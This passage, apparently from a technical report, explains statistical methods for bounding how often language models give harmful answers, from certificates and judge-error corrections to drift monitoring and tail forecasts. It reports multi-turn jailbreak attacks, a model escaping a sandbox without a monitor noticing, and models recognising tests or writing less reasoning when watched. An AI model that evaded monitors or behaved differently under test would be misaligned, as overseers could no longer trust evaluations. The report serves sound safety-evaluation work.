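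Repairing failures as they appear doesn't get around the limit either. In data that Littlewood and Strigini took from a command and control system, total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th and the 130th failure, while the estimated time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Testing tends to find the frequent faults first, so each later fault takes longer to find and repairing it improves the system less. A repair can also introduce a new fault. This is a serious problem for language models, because retraining can change answers unrelated to the original failure. Tests that the old version passed are then no longer a sample of the new version's behavior.

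In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) said their 1993 argument was that each claim needs a certain amount of evidence, and that the limit on what testing can show moves as more testing becomes feasible. They denied having set a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 demands, although readers had often understood them that way. Faster computers had by then made very long simulated tests feasible, so doubt shifted to the test equipment and to the "oracle" (the procedure that decides whether an output is correct), which for a language model is the harm judge.

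### Certificates for families of inputs

Clopper-Pearson intervals apply to anything a tester can sample at random and mark as pass or fail. Several research groups use them to "certify" a model over a family of inputs too large to test one by one. They define a probability distribution over the family, draw a sample from it and report the interval.

*Certifying Counterfactual Bias in LLMs* (Chaudhary, Hu and colleagues, 2025) introduced LLMCert-B, which does this for social bias. Each draw is a set of prompts that are identical except for the demographic group they mention, such as the same question about a woman and about a man. The software puts the same random prefix in front of every prompt in the set and collects the model's answers. The set passes if a bias detector finds no disparity between the answers. The certificate is an interval for the probability that a set passes.

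The prefixes come from one of three distributions. The simplest consists of random sequences of tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes). The second consists of known jailbreaks (texts that get a model to ignore its safety training), recombined and with some tokens randomly changed. The third consists of a jailbreak's embedding with random noise added, and can be used only when the tester can feed embeddings straight into the model. Prefixes based on jailbreaks easily got past the safety training of leading models of the time, and larger models weren't consistently fairer than smaller ones.

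Each LLMCert-B certificate applies to one starting set of prompts, one distribution of prefixes and one bias detector. It describes average behaviour over that distribution, so a prefix that always produces a biased answer hardly affects it if the chance of drawing that prefix is one in a billion.

In *How Catastrophic is Your LLM?*, Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) extend the idea to conversations with C3LLM. They started from 68 harmful requests in a public benchmark, 28 about chemical and biological weapons and 40 about cybercrime. For each request, they had language models write related but milder questions, often about a person or book connected with the subject, and kept 100. These questions form a graph in which two questions are linked if their embeddings are similar but not nearly identical. A conversation is a sequence of five different questions. It counts as a failure if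 any of the five answers reveals what the original request asked for, as judged by OpenAI's GPT-4o.

The researchers drew conversations from four distributions:

- **Random with jailbreaks:** each question comes at random from the remaining questions, with a 20% chance that a jailbreak precedes it.
- **Graph path:** each question is linked to the next, as in a conversation that stays on a subject.
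- **Graph path to a harmful end:** the last question must also be close to the original request.
- **Adaptive:** after an answer, the next question is more likely to be closer to the harmful request, and after a refusal it is more likely to be further away.

For each request and distribution, they sampled 50 conversations and computed a 95% interval for the probability of failure. The table gives the median lower and upper limits across requests for two of the distributions.

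| Model | Chemical and biological, random with jailbreaks | Cybercrime, random with jailbreaks | Cybercrime, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nova Premier (Amazon) | 0.5–13.7% | 0–7.1% | 0–7.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (Anthropic) | 0.1–10.6% | 2.8–20.5% | 19.5–46.7% |
| gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI) | 2.8–20.5% | 8.6–31.4% | 31.8–60.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B (Meta) | 21.2–48.8% | 37.4–66.3% | 39.3–68.2% |
| Mistral Large (Mistral) | 55.4–82.1% | 65.2–89.2% | 56.5–83.0% |
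| DeepSeek-R1 (DeepSeek) | 55.4–82.1% | 72.1–93.5% | 54.3–81.3% |

The highest lower bound is 72.1%, for DeepSeek-R1 on cybercrime. It corresponds to 42 or 43 harmful conversations out of 50. The 72.1% is a median over 40 requests, so it isn't itself a 95% bound on any single quantity. It also doesn't describe ordinary use, because the researchers built every conversation around a harmful request.

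With 50 conversations, even a perfect record leaves an upper limit of 7.1%, the figure for Nova Premier on cybercrime. Certificates of this size can show that a model is dangerous under a given attack, but can't show that it is safe. (Amazon, which makes Nova Premier, supported the research and employed three of its authors. The paper attributes the model's low figures largely to built-in guardrails that block unsafe content.)

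The choice of distribution affects the interval nearly as much as the choice of model. For Claude Sonnet 4 on cybercrime, the interval rises from 2.8–20.5% to 19.5–46.7% when the attacker adapts to refusals. Jailbreaks had little effect on the safer models, but adapting to refusals or staying on one subject often worked better. A regulator who reads "certified below 21%" would need to know what kind of attacker the researchers assumed.

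Wang and colleagues also sent each question on its own. For DeepSeek-R1 on cybercrime, the certified lower bound exceeded the single-question failure rate by more than five percentage points in 157 of what should be 160 combinations of request and distribution. Part of this gap arises because a conversation gives the model five chances to fail. If each question succeeded independently 20% of the time, 67% of five-question conversations would contain a failure. But the researchers also found harmful questions that models refused on their own and answered among other questions, even unrelated ones.

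### Bounds for a single prompt

Sampling is a poor way to study a single dangerous prompt with a tiny elicitation probability, because a tester will probably see no failures and get a lower bound of zero. A tester who can read the model's next-token probabilities can instead calculate part of the elicitation probability.

The possible answers to a prompt form a tree. The root is the empty answer, each branch adds one token, and the probability of a complete answer is the product of the probabilities along its path. The exact elicitation probability is the sum of the probabilities of all harmful answers. No computer can list them all, but the total probability of those found so far is a lower bound, because the missing ones can only increase the total.

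Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, search this tree for harmful answers using the model's internal activations, the vectors it computes while processing text. They take 64 harmful and 64 harmless responses to the prompt, average the activations for each group, and subtract one average from the other to get a direction that tends to go with harmful text. The algorithm gives each partial answer a score that combines its probability with how well its activations line up with this direction, and repeatedly extends the answer with the highest score. When the judge labels a partial answer harmful, the algorithm adds that answer's whole probability to the lower bound, assuming that no continuation can make it harmless.

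If the direction guides the search poorly, the search finds fewer harmful answers, but the bound stays correct. The bound has no sampling error, so it doesn't need a confidence level such as 95%. It depends on the exact prompt, the model's weights, the judge, the maximum answer length (128 tokens in the experiments) and the sampling settings, such as temperature, which controls how likely the model is to draw unlikely tokens.

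In one experiment, the researchers asked Llama 3.2 3B, a small Meta model, for the ingredients of an explosive. On a budget of 1,000 tokens, ordinary sampling at temperature 1 found no harmful answers and gave an interval of 0 to 5.2% for their probability. The tree search gave a lower bound of about 4 in 10 million. This proves that the model can produce the harmful answer, but its probability could still lie anywhere within a range of five orders of magnitude.

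Tree search can do much worse than sampling where harmful answers are common. In one setting, the judge labelled 8.6% of the larger Llama 3.1 8B's answers harmful when the model was asked for ways to rob a bank. Clopper-Pearson gave a lower bound of 2.4%, while the tree search gave only 4 in a billion. When many different wordings are harmful, a search that adds up their probabilities one at a time covers very little of the total. The judge in both experiments was a list of forbidden words, which is quick to apply but can flag an answer that merely mentions one.

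*BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) bounds the probability from above and below. Its program, also named BEAVER, keeps running totals of the probability of answers known to be safe, known to be harmful and still unresolved. At each step it takes the most probable unresolved text. If the text is a complete answer, the judge labels it. Otherwise, the program runs the model once to get the probability of each possible next token.

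In the paper's toy example, a model is asked to list some files and replies with a computer command. The judge forbids commands that could do damage, such as deleting files. After eight runs of the model, safe answers account for 58% of the probability and harmful ones for 9%, with 33% unresolved. The probability of a harmful answer is therefore certain to be between 9% and 42%. Running longer can only narrow the range. The researchers proved that no other method that extends one text at a time can resolve everything above a chosen probability in fewer runs than this one.

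Wadhwa and colleagues tested five openly available models on leaking email addresses, writing insecure code and producing toxic text, using 300 adversarial prompts for each task. A prompt counted as risky if the model's chance of a harmful answer was above 10%. On toxicity, BEAVER certified 7.6 times as many prompts as risky as a method that added up the probabilities of sampled answers, with less than a quarter of the computation. On insecure code, it certified only 1.2 times as many. They also reimplemented the search by Nazeri and colleagues and ran it on 50 toxicity prompts with the model Gemma-3-12B. The search certified 20 prompts as risky, and BEAVER certified 47.

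BEAVER tested answers of at most 32 tokens, or roughly 25 words. Longer answers have many more possible wordings, each with a tiny probability, so more of the total probability stays unresolved. This happens even when the answers are safe. In a test of a model that reasons before it answers, the model decided to refuse a toxic request in 301 cases, but BEAVER could certify the answer that followed as safe in only one of them, because a refusal can be worded in so many ways. The pharmacy's chatbot might write 200 words about a medicine, which is far more than the method can currently handle.

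The bounds hold only for the tested weights, prompt and length limit, with sampling at temperature 1 and a judge that always gives the same label to the same text. An auditor who can only send queries can use C3LLM but not the two tree methods, which also need the model's token probabilities.

Wadhwa and colleagues used the Clopper-Pearson method to generalize beyond individual prompts. They drew their 300 prompts at random from a large family of requests combined with adversarial instructions, counted how many BEAVER certified as risky, and computed an interval for the share of the whole family that it would certify as risky. For Gemma-3-12B on toxicity, the count was 281 and the 95% interval was 90% to 96%. Only the lower end is a bound on the true share of risky prompts, because undecided prompts count as not risky. For Qwen2.5-14B, BEAVER certified 262 prompts as risky and none as safe,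 which gives an interval of 83% to 91%, but the 38 undecided prompts could all be risky.

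## Why a measured rate can differ from the rate in use

A confidence bound accounts only for chance in which queries and answers a tester draws. The measured rate can also differ from the rate in use because the harm judge mislabels answers, the test queries are unlike the ones customers send, the model behaves differently during a test, or something changes after the test ends. A larger sample narrows the interval around the measured rate but doesn't correct any of these errors.

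### Mistakes by the harm judge

Suppose a chatbot gives a harmful answer to one query in 10,000, and another language model acts as the harm judge. The judge catches 90% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. A million answers would give roughly these results:

| | Answers | Flagged as harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 100 | 90 |
| Harmless | 999,900 | 9,999 |
| All | 1,000,000 | 10,089 |

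The measured failure rate is about 1%, a hundred times the true rate, and fewer than 1% of the flags are correct. Doctors face the same problem when they screen healthy people for a rare disease. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the standard correction for screening tests in 1978, and researchers now apply it to language models used as judges.

Let p be the true failure rate, s the share of harmful answers that the judge flags (its sensitivity), and f the share of harmless answers that it flags (its false-positive rate). The share of all answers that it flags, r, is then

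r = s × p + f × (1 − p)

and solving for p gives the Rogan-Gladen estimate:

p = (r − f) / (s − f).

In the example, this is (1.0089% − 1%) / (90% − 1%), which gives the true rate of 0.01%. The correction works only if the judge does better than guessing, meaning that s is larger than f, as *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) notes. If s is only slightly larger, the formula divides by a number close to zero, and the result becomes unstable, according to *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026).

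When failures are rare, a small error in the estimated false-positive rate can make the corrected failure rate badly wrong, even with a good judge. If the true failure rate is 0.01% and the false-positive rate is 1%, an error of 0.1 percentage points in the false-positive rate is ten times as large as the failure rate. A tester who believes the false-positive rate is 1.1% gets a corrected failure rate of about −0.1%, which is impossible. A tester who believes it is 0.9% gets about 0.12%, which is 12 times the true rate.

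Testers estimate s and f from a calibration set, which is a set of answers that both people and the judge have labelled. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty in those estimates. Apart from small adjustments, it rests on the variance

[ r(1 − r)/n + (1 − p)² × f(1 − f)/m₀ + p² × s(1 − s)/m₁ ] / (s − f)²,

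where n is the number of answers labelled by the judge alone, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of harmless and harmful answers in the calibration set. The judge is cheap to run, so n can be huge and the first term almost disappears. When failures are rare, nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from f.

Estimating f to within 0.1 percentage points would require people to label about 38,000 harmless answers, which would take a pharmacist who reads 200 a day 190 working days. The estimated failure rate could still be off by about 1,100 per million in either direction. Getting it to within 50 per million would take about 19 million labels. Counting harmful answers in a random sample, without using the judge, would take about 154,000 labels for the same precision.

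Lee and colleagues worked out when a judge is worth using, given a fixed number of human labels and unlimited judge labels. For a judge that is right 90% of the time on both harmful and harmless answers, the corrected estimate has lower variance than a plain human count only if the true rate is between about 17% and 83%. For the judge in the example, the lower limit is about 1.4%. To be useful for failures as rare as one in 10,000, that judge would have to flag fewer than about one in 14,000 harmless answers.

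They also checked seven real judges on Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two answers. None was accurate enough to beat human labels alone, though stronger judges such as Claude Opus 4.6 came closer. On AlpacaEval, an easier task, the much smaller GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough.

The correction works well for common outcomes. In one simulation, the judge accepted 30% of incorrect answers and rejected 10% of correct ones. With 1,000 test answers and 200 calibration labels, the usual 95% interval almost never contained the true accuracy, while the corrected interval contained it about 95% of the time.

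Analysts often replace a negative estimate with zero. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) did this in a study of scientific reviews, where a classifier looked for similar pairs of items. The classifier had wrongly matched 3 of 94 dissimilar pairs (3.2%) in calibration, so the researchers reported zero whenever it matched a smaller share of pairs. Readers of a safety report could mistake such a zero for evidence that no failures occur. Three errors in 94 are consistent with a false-positive rate from about 0.7% to 9%, so the report should also give the upper confidence bound.

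A judge that flags nothing is even less informative. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), the judge reported no defects in a batch of conversations from transaction agents in commercial use, but human reviewers confirmed 23. Because r was zero, the Rogan-Gladen estimate couldn't be above zero for any s and f, so the correction recovered none of these defects.

For rare failures, a judge is more useful for choosing which answers people should read. In the example, a pharmacist could review all 10,089 flagged answers in about 50 working days and would find the 90 harmful ones. This would show that at least 90 of the million answers were harmful, without assuming anything about the judge's error rates. It wouldn't give an upper limit, because nobody would have read the other 989,911 answers. Even if people read a random sample of 10,000 of those and found no failures, there could still be up to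 about 300 more harmful answers per million.

### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference corrects the average directly, without separate estimates of s and f. The tester runs the judge on every answer and has people label a random sample, then computes

failure rate = judge's rate on all answers + (human rate − judge's rate) on the sample.

Suppose people label 20,000 of the million answers and find 2 harmful ones (0.010%), while the judge flagged 202 of the same 20,000 (1.010%). The corrected rate is 1.009% + 0.010% − 1.010% = 0.009%. The method also works for outcomes that aren't simply harmful or harmless, such as losses of different sizes.

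The 95% margin here is about ±0.14 percentage points, ten times as wide as the margin from the 20,000 human labels alone. The judge's many false flags add more noise than its correct ones remove. A refinement called PPI++ deals with this by multiplying the judge's contribution by a factor λ chosen to minimise the variance:

failure rate = human rate on the sample + λ × (judge's rate on all answers − judge's rate on the sample).

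In the example, the best λ is about 0.009, which gives the judge's labels almost no weight, so the interval is less than 1% narrower than with human labels alone. If 10% of answers were harmful, the same judge would cut the variance by about 80%, equivalent to collecting five times as many human labels. A judge therefore saves almost no human work when failures are very rare, though it saves a lot when they are common.

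Prediction-powered inference also requires the labelled sample to resemble the full set of answers. Developers often include many failures in calibration sets to study how the judge handles them. If half the labelled answers were harmful, the failure rate in that sample would be 50% according to human labellers and 45.5% according to the judge. Adding the difference of 4.5 points to the judge's overall rate would give a failure rate of 5.5% for a chatbot whose true rate is 0.01%. Lee and colleagues confirmed this weakness in simulations where the share of correct answers differed between the calibration and test sets. The Rogan-Gladen estimate stayed unbiased because it uses the judge's error rates within each class.

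An estimate corrected for a judge's error rates stays unbiased only while those error rates hold. A judge may be stricter with long answers than short ones, or miss harmful advice in an unfamiliar style. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* points out that testers could in principle reuse one calibration of a judge for several models, if its error rates were the same for all of them.

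It is risky to assume that a monitor's miss rate on earlier models will hold for a newer one. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, had models try to escape a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, while a monitor checked their actions but not their written reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts that Claude Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without an alarm, against less than 15% for earlier models, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report. The 45% excludes the 64% of episodes in which the model refused. Some attempts could also fail for reasons unrelated to the monitor, so the figure isn't exactly the monitor's miss rate, but a calibration on the earlier models would probably have understated how often the monitor missed attempts by Claude Mythos 5.2.

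### Test queries that differ from real traffic

Testers often send more risky queries than customers do, because a random sample of traffic would contain few of them. They can correct for this by giving each test query a weight equal to its kind's share of real traffic divided by its share of the test. In symbols, with D(q) and e(q) as before and T(q) as query q's share of the test,

failure rate in use = Σ T(q) × [D(q) / T(q)] × e(q), summed over all tested queries.

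The T(q) terms cancel, which leaves the failure rate for real traffic.

Suppose the pharmacy tests 10,000 queries, half of them medical.

| Kind of query | Test queries | Harmful answers | Share of test | Share of traffic | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parcels and refunds | 2,000 | 0 | 20% | 90% | 4.5 |
| Product questions | 3,000 | 0 | 30% | 9% | 0.3 |
| Doses, symptoms, combining medicines | 5,000 | 10 | 50% | 1% | 0.02 |

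The raw failure rate is 1,000 per million. After weighting, the ten failures count as 0.2 of a failure in 10,000 queries, or 20 per million. The true rate is 29 per million. The other nine per million come from product questions, which fail about once in 10,000, so a failure is unlikely to appear in 3,000 tests.

Testing more medical questions gives a much more precise estimate for the riskiest group than drawing 10,000 queries from traffic, which would include only about 100 medical questions. The 95% interval for the group's contribution runs from about 10 to 37 failures per million. But the pharmacy now knows less about parcel questions. Even with no failures in 2,000 tests, their failure rate could be as high as 0.15%, which would add 1,350 failures per million because they make up 90% of traffic. To rule this out, the pharmacy needs more tests or other evidence, such as a design that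 lets the chatbot only read out tracking data in response to a parcel question.

Weights are easy to update, because the pharmacy only has to count the kinds of query it receives. If a flu outbreak doubles the share of medical questions, the weighted estimate rises from 20 to 40 per million without any new tests. The new estimate is accurate only if the medical questions stay similar. If parents start asking about doses for infants and the test covered adults, the new weight will multiply the wrong failure rate.

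Reweighting can't account for inputs that nobody tested, because there are no results to weight. Suppose customers start sending photographs of their prescriptions, and these make up 0.5% of traffic. The chatbot might handle all of them safely or none of them, so they could add anywhere from zero to 5,000 failures per million queries. The upper end is a hundred times the pharmacy's threshold of 50, but the weighted estimate wouldn't change. Without other evidence about the untested queries, a valid upper bound has to count all of them as failures.

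The weights also require data on real traffic, which the company doing the testing may lack. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, March 2026), a NIST report, draws on three workshops and a review of 87 papers. One source it cites found that developers don't know how people use their models unless deployers monitor use or pass on information from customers. Another noted that activity logs may contain personal data that a company can't legally share without consent. The developer may therefore have the test results while the pharmacy has the traffic data, so neither can calculate the weighted rate alone.

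### Models that recognise a test

If a model acts differently when it suspects a test, its measured rate can differ from its rate in use, just as a medical student may wash their hands more carefully when an examiner is in the room. Responses in testing and in use are then not exchangeable, because being in a test affects the answer.

The size of the error depends on two differences. If a is the share of cases in which the model suspects a test, then

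rate in use − rate in test = (a in test − a in use) × (failure rate without suspicion − failure rate with suspicion),

assuming that suspicion is the only relevant difference between test and use. Suppose a model suspects a test in 96% of test cases and 10% of real ones, and fails on 10 queries per million when suspicious and 100 per million otherwise. Its failure rate would be about 14 per million in the test and 91 in use. If suspicion made no difference to its behavior, or were equally common in both settings, there would be no error.

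The 96% is a real result (the other figures are invented). In 96% of episodes in a test for AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, 凤凰网科技 reported. The figure doesn't show that the model concluded it was being evaluated, or that it behaved better because it considered the possibility. It also comes from one test of a pre-release version and doesn't measure how often the same thought occurs in ordinary use.

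Very few episodes therefore show what the model does when it doesn't suspect a test. If the same proportion held in a test of 10,000 queries without a failure, only 400 would be free of suspicion. The upper bound on the failure rate from those 400 alone is 0.75%, compared with 0.03% from the full test. Even the 0.75% bound assumes that the model writes down its suspicions. AISI's tests of an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, suggest otherwise. That model correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions, according to IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*. The figures for its predecessor were 72% and 11%.

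Anthropic checks the model's internal computations for unspoken suspicion of being tested. An investigator with interpretability tools reviews each transcript from an automated audit, and a judge scores how far awareness of a test affected what the model did. The judge found that awareness shaped a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how much, or in which direction, these choices changed. The objection is right for anyone who needs a failure rate, because the formula can't be used without the second difference.

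Researchers can estimate the effect of test awareness by raising or lowering a model's awareness that it is being tested and measuring the failure rate again. In a talk summarised as *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025), Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, said that removing awareness increased covert harmful behavior and adding it reduced such behavior. Ordinary tests would therefore have underestimated the risk from those models. The size of the effect may differ in other models, and an intervention strong enough to remove suspicion may also change other behavior.

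Labelling a sample of real conversations avoids the need for an artificial test, but harm may occur before anyone reads them. Telling a model that it is being monitored can also change its behavior. According to 凤凰网科技, OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when told about a monitor.

### Checking every day

Even an accurate test goes out of date. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) lists several causes of drift, including new kinds of users and prompts, changes in the documents a model looks up, model updates and new attacks. A fixed-sample bound isn't designed to be recomputed every day on newly labeled answers to keep up with these changes.

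A test's 5% false-alarm rate applies to a single look at the data. If the pharmacy ran a separate test on each day's answers, the chance of at least one false alarm in 30 days could reach 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 79%. Pooling all the data since launch slows the increase, because each day's result overlaps with the last. But for a standard two-sided test on normally distributed data, the chance is still about 19% after ten equally spaced looks and 37% after 100, and it keeps rising towards certainty. Stopping a test as soon as the count looks good raises the error rate for the same reason.

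A confidence sequence is a series of bounds designed for repeated checking. For an ordinary 95% upper bound Uₙ on a failure rate p,

P(p ≤ Uₙ) ≥ 95% for each sample size n, taken separately.

For a confidence sequence,

P(p ≤ Uₙ for every n at once) ≥ 95%.

The tester can look after every answer and stop at any time, for any reason, without weakening the guarantee.

Confidence sequences are closely related to e-processes, which measure accumulating evidence against a hypothesis. An e-process can be thought of as a bet. Suppose the pharmacy wants an alarm if its failure rate goes above p₀ = 50 per million, and particularly wants to catch a rise to p₁ = 200 per million. A gambler starts with capital of 1 and bets that the rate is above p₀. Each harmful answer multiplies the capital by p₁/p₀, which is 4. Each harmless answer multiplies it by (1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀), which is very slightly below 1.

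If the true rate is 50 per million or less, the average multiplier is at most 1, so the gambler can't expect to make money. By Ville's inequality (1939), the capital then has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. The pharmacy can therefore raise an alarm when the capital reaches 20 and keep its lifetime chance of a false alarm to at most 5%.

With 20,000 answers a day, the harmless answers alone shrink the capital to about a twentieth of its value each day. Overall, a day with one failure multiplies the capital by 0.2, and a day with three failures multiplies it by 3.2. Three failures a day from the start would set off the alarm on the third day.

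*On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (2025) tests the hypothesis that the expected loss, given what has happened so far, is at or below the limit at every moment. The query mix can therefore change every day without causing excess false alarms, as long as the expected loss stays within the limit.

A bound that stays valid under repeated checking is looser. After 10,000 answers without a failure, the Clopper-Pearson bound is 300 per million, while one common confidence sequence, built by averaging over many possible bets, gives about 820. To reach a bound of 50 per million, the pharmacy would need about 193,000 answers without a failure using that sequence, compared with 60,000 using Clopper-Pearson.

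An e-process can also be slow to detect a late change. After a month without failures, the gambler has almost nothing left and would need a long run of days with many failures to recover. Change-point methods fix this by resetting the capital to 1 whenever it falls below 1. The guarantee then covers the average time between false alarms instead of the lifetime probability of one. If the pharmacy updates the capital once a day and sets the alarm at 365, false alarms will be at least a year apart on average. Three failures a day would then set off the alarm on the sixth day after the change.

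The pharmacy may want to know whether the system has become worse than it was in testing. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) computes an upper bound on the risk in the test data and a lower bound on the risk in use, and updates the lower bound with each new label. An alarm goes off when the lower bound exceeds the upper bound by more than a chosen tolerance. The tolerance prevents alarms over trivial changes, but an imprecise test makes the alarm insensitive. If the pharmacy's test gave an upper bound of 300 per million, the alarm would not go off until the live rate was clearly above 300 per million.

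### Labels for monitoring

All these calculations treat the labels as correct, and correct labels are hard to get in time. If a pharmacist reads 200 answers a day, detecting a rise from 50 to 200 failures per million with the e-process above would take at least 118 working days on average. A language model could read all 20,000 answers, but it would introduce judge error again. With the judge from the first example, a doubling of the failure rate from 100 to 200 per million would raise the share of flagged answers only from 1.009% to 1.018%. An equally small change in the share of harmless answers the judge flags could hide that rise or imitate it.

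*Drift-to-Action Controllers* (Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues, 2026) describes Drift2Act, a system designed to use scarce labels efficiently. It monitors signals that need no labels, such as drift in embeddings, and requests more labels when they suggest a problem. It picks the cases to label at random from a recent window and computes an upper bound on the error rate that stays valid under repeated checks. If the bound exceeds the limit, the system stops predicting, hands cases to people, and may return to an older model or retrain. In experiments on two image collections and a synthetic data stream, it almost never exceeded the limit without a safeguard active. The pharmacy's limit is much harder to verify, because a bound of 50 per million would need at least 60,000 labels in each window with no failures among them, which is three full days of traffic.

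*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) tested e-processes on the smaller problem of stopping a single bad answer or conversation before it finishes. A second model scored the text as it appeared, and a monitor raised an alarm based on the scores. The paper compared two monitors from *E-valuator* (2025), which build an e-process from estimated distributions of the scores, with a simple cut-off set using labelled examples.

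On maths problems answered by the small model Mistral-7B, one of the e-process monitors exceeded its false-alarm limit at the 5% and 10% settings. A likely reason is that the monitor must estimate its multipliers from data, and the guarantee requires their average to be at most 1. The simple cut-off stayed within its limits and caught wrong answers earlier, about halfway through the text.

The quality of the scores mattered more than the choice of monitor in the harmful-content tests. With scores from Llama Guard, a general safety classifier, the monitors caught fewer than 80% of the failures in conversations where people tried to provoke harmful replies. On another dataset, with a classifier trained for that task, they caught nearly all of them. The monitors limit the chance of a false alarm in each harmless conversation rather than over the system's lifetime. If each of the pharmacy's daily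 queries were a separate conversation, a 5% limit would allow about 1,000 false alarms a day.

Rao and colleagues found that many of the people who would use such methods lack basic guidance. Workshop participants said it was often unclear what to monitor and how, and one complained that uncertainty in monitoring results was "in fact, ignored". NIST (2026) lists how often to monitor and how to combine automated checks with human ones as open questions. Confidence sequences remove one statistical obstacle to frequent checks, but the supply of reliable labels still limits what they can detect.

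Another participant was unsure what the plan should be after an anomaly. The pharmacy could decide before launch that an alarm will switch off medical answers until a pharmacist has read the flagged conversations.

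## Estimating rare and worst-case failures

A test of 10,000 answers will almost certainly miss a failure that happens once in a million. OpenAI has a simulation that estimates how often its models misbehave on queries like those in real use. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) points out that this simulation also loses resolution when the behaviour is rare enough. Testers have two main ways around this. They can measure how close each query comes to causing a failure and extrapolate, or they can make failures more common during the test and correct the estimate afterwards.

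### How close a query comes to failing

A pass-or-fail label discards most of the information about a query. Let p(x) be the elicitation probability of a query x, the chance that one sampled answer to it is harmful. If p(x) is 1% for one wording of the paracetamol question, the pharmacy's chatbot gives a dangerous answer about once in 100 tries and will probably pass a single test. A tester can estimate p(x) by asking the same question many times or, if the harmful behaviour is one exact sentence, calculate it from the model's next-token probabilities.

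*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) uses elicitation probabilities to define three measures of risk for n queries x₁, …, xₙ drawn from the query distribution. Most of the team worked at Anthropic.

- **Worst-query risk** is the highest elicitation probability among the n queries: max p(xᵢ).
- **Behaviour frequency** is the share of queries whose elicitation probability is above a chosen threshold τ: P(p(x) > τ).
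- **Aggregate risk** is the probability of at least one harmful output when each query is asked once: 1 − (1 − p(x₁)) × (1 − p(x₂)) × … × (1 − p(xₙ)).

Worst-case failures can differ greatly between systems with the same failure rate. Suppose two chatbots each answer the same 10,000 different queries. One has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing on each query, while the other always fails on one query and never on the rest.

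| | Small risk on every query | One query that always fails |
|---|---|---|
| Expected failures | 1 | 1 |
| Worst-query risk | 0.01% | 100% |
| Behaviour frequency (τ = 50%) | 0 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Aggregate risk | 63% | 100% |

Worst-query risk matters most when people can share prompts that produce harmful outputs, while aggregate risk matters most when a single harmful output would be a disaster. Aggregate risk can be high even if no individual query is dangerous.

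### The Gumbel-tail forecast

Let Q(n) be the threshold such that one query in n has an elicitation probability of at least Q(n). This is a quantile, like value at risk in finance. Jones and colleagues use Q(n) to forecast the worst-query risk among n queries. With 1,000 test queries, a developer can estimate Q(100) directly and Q(1,000) roughly. To forecast the risk for much larger n, they extrapolate from the estimates at smaller n.

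The first step is to put the probabilities on a scale where the pattern is close to a straight line. Each query gets the score

ψ = −log(−log p),

using natural logarithms. The score rises with p and has no upper or lower limit, so an extrapolation can never produce a probability above 100%. An elicitation probability of 0.1% has a score of −1.93, 1% has −1.53, and 50% has 0.37.

Let S(ψ) be the share of queries that score above ψ. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, shows that under fairly general conditions the highest of many random values follows one of three families of distribution. In the Gumbel family, the logarithm of S is nearly a straight line at high scores:

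log S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b.

The slope a is negative because fewer queries reach higher scores. The theory doesn't determine which of the three families applies to a language model. Jones and colleagues chose Gumbel partly by analogy with how a model's training error falls with more training, then tested its predictions.

They estimate a and b by fitting a line to the ten highest test scores. In a standard version of this fit, 1/(m + 1) of queries are assumed to score above the highest of m test scores, 2/(m + 1) above the second highest, and so on. With 1,000 test queries, the line is therefore fitted to frequencies from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000.

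By definition, one query in n scores above the forecast score, which we can write as ψₙ. Substituting S = 1/n gives

−log n = aψₙ + b, so ψₙ = −(log n + b) / a.

The paper prints this last formula with −b in place of +b, which doesn't follow from the line before it. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, give the version with +b. Converting the score back to a probability gives

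−log Q(n) = e^(b/a) × n^(1/a).

Each tenfold increase in n therefore multiplies −log Q(n) by the same factor, 10^(1/a), which is less than 1.

Suppose the pharmacy tests 1,000 questions about combining medicines. One in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 0.1%, and one in 1,000 has at least 1%. The values of −log p are 6.91 and 4.61, so the factor is 2/3. (In this example a is about −5.7 and b about −15.6. With the sign as printed, the formula would give 98% for the 1-in-1,000 question instead of 1%.)

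| One question in | −log p | Elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.91 | 0.1% (measured) |
| 1,000 | 4.61 | 1% (measured) |
| 10,000 | 3.07 | 4.6% (forecast) |
| 100,000 | 2.05 | 13% (forecast) |
| 1,000,000 | 1.36 | 26% (forecast) |

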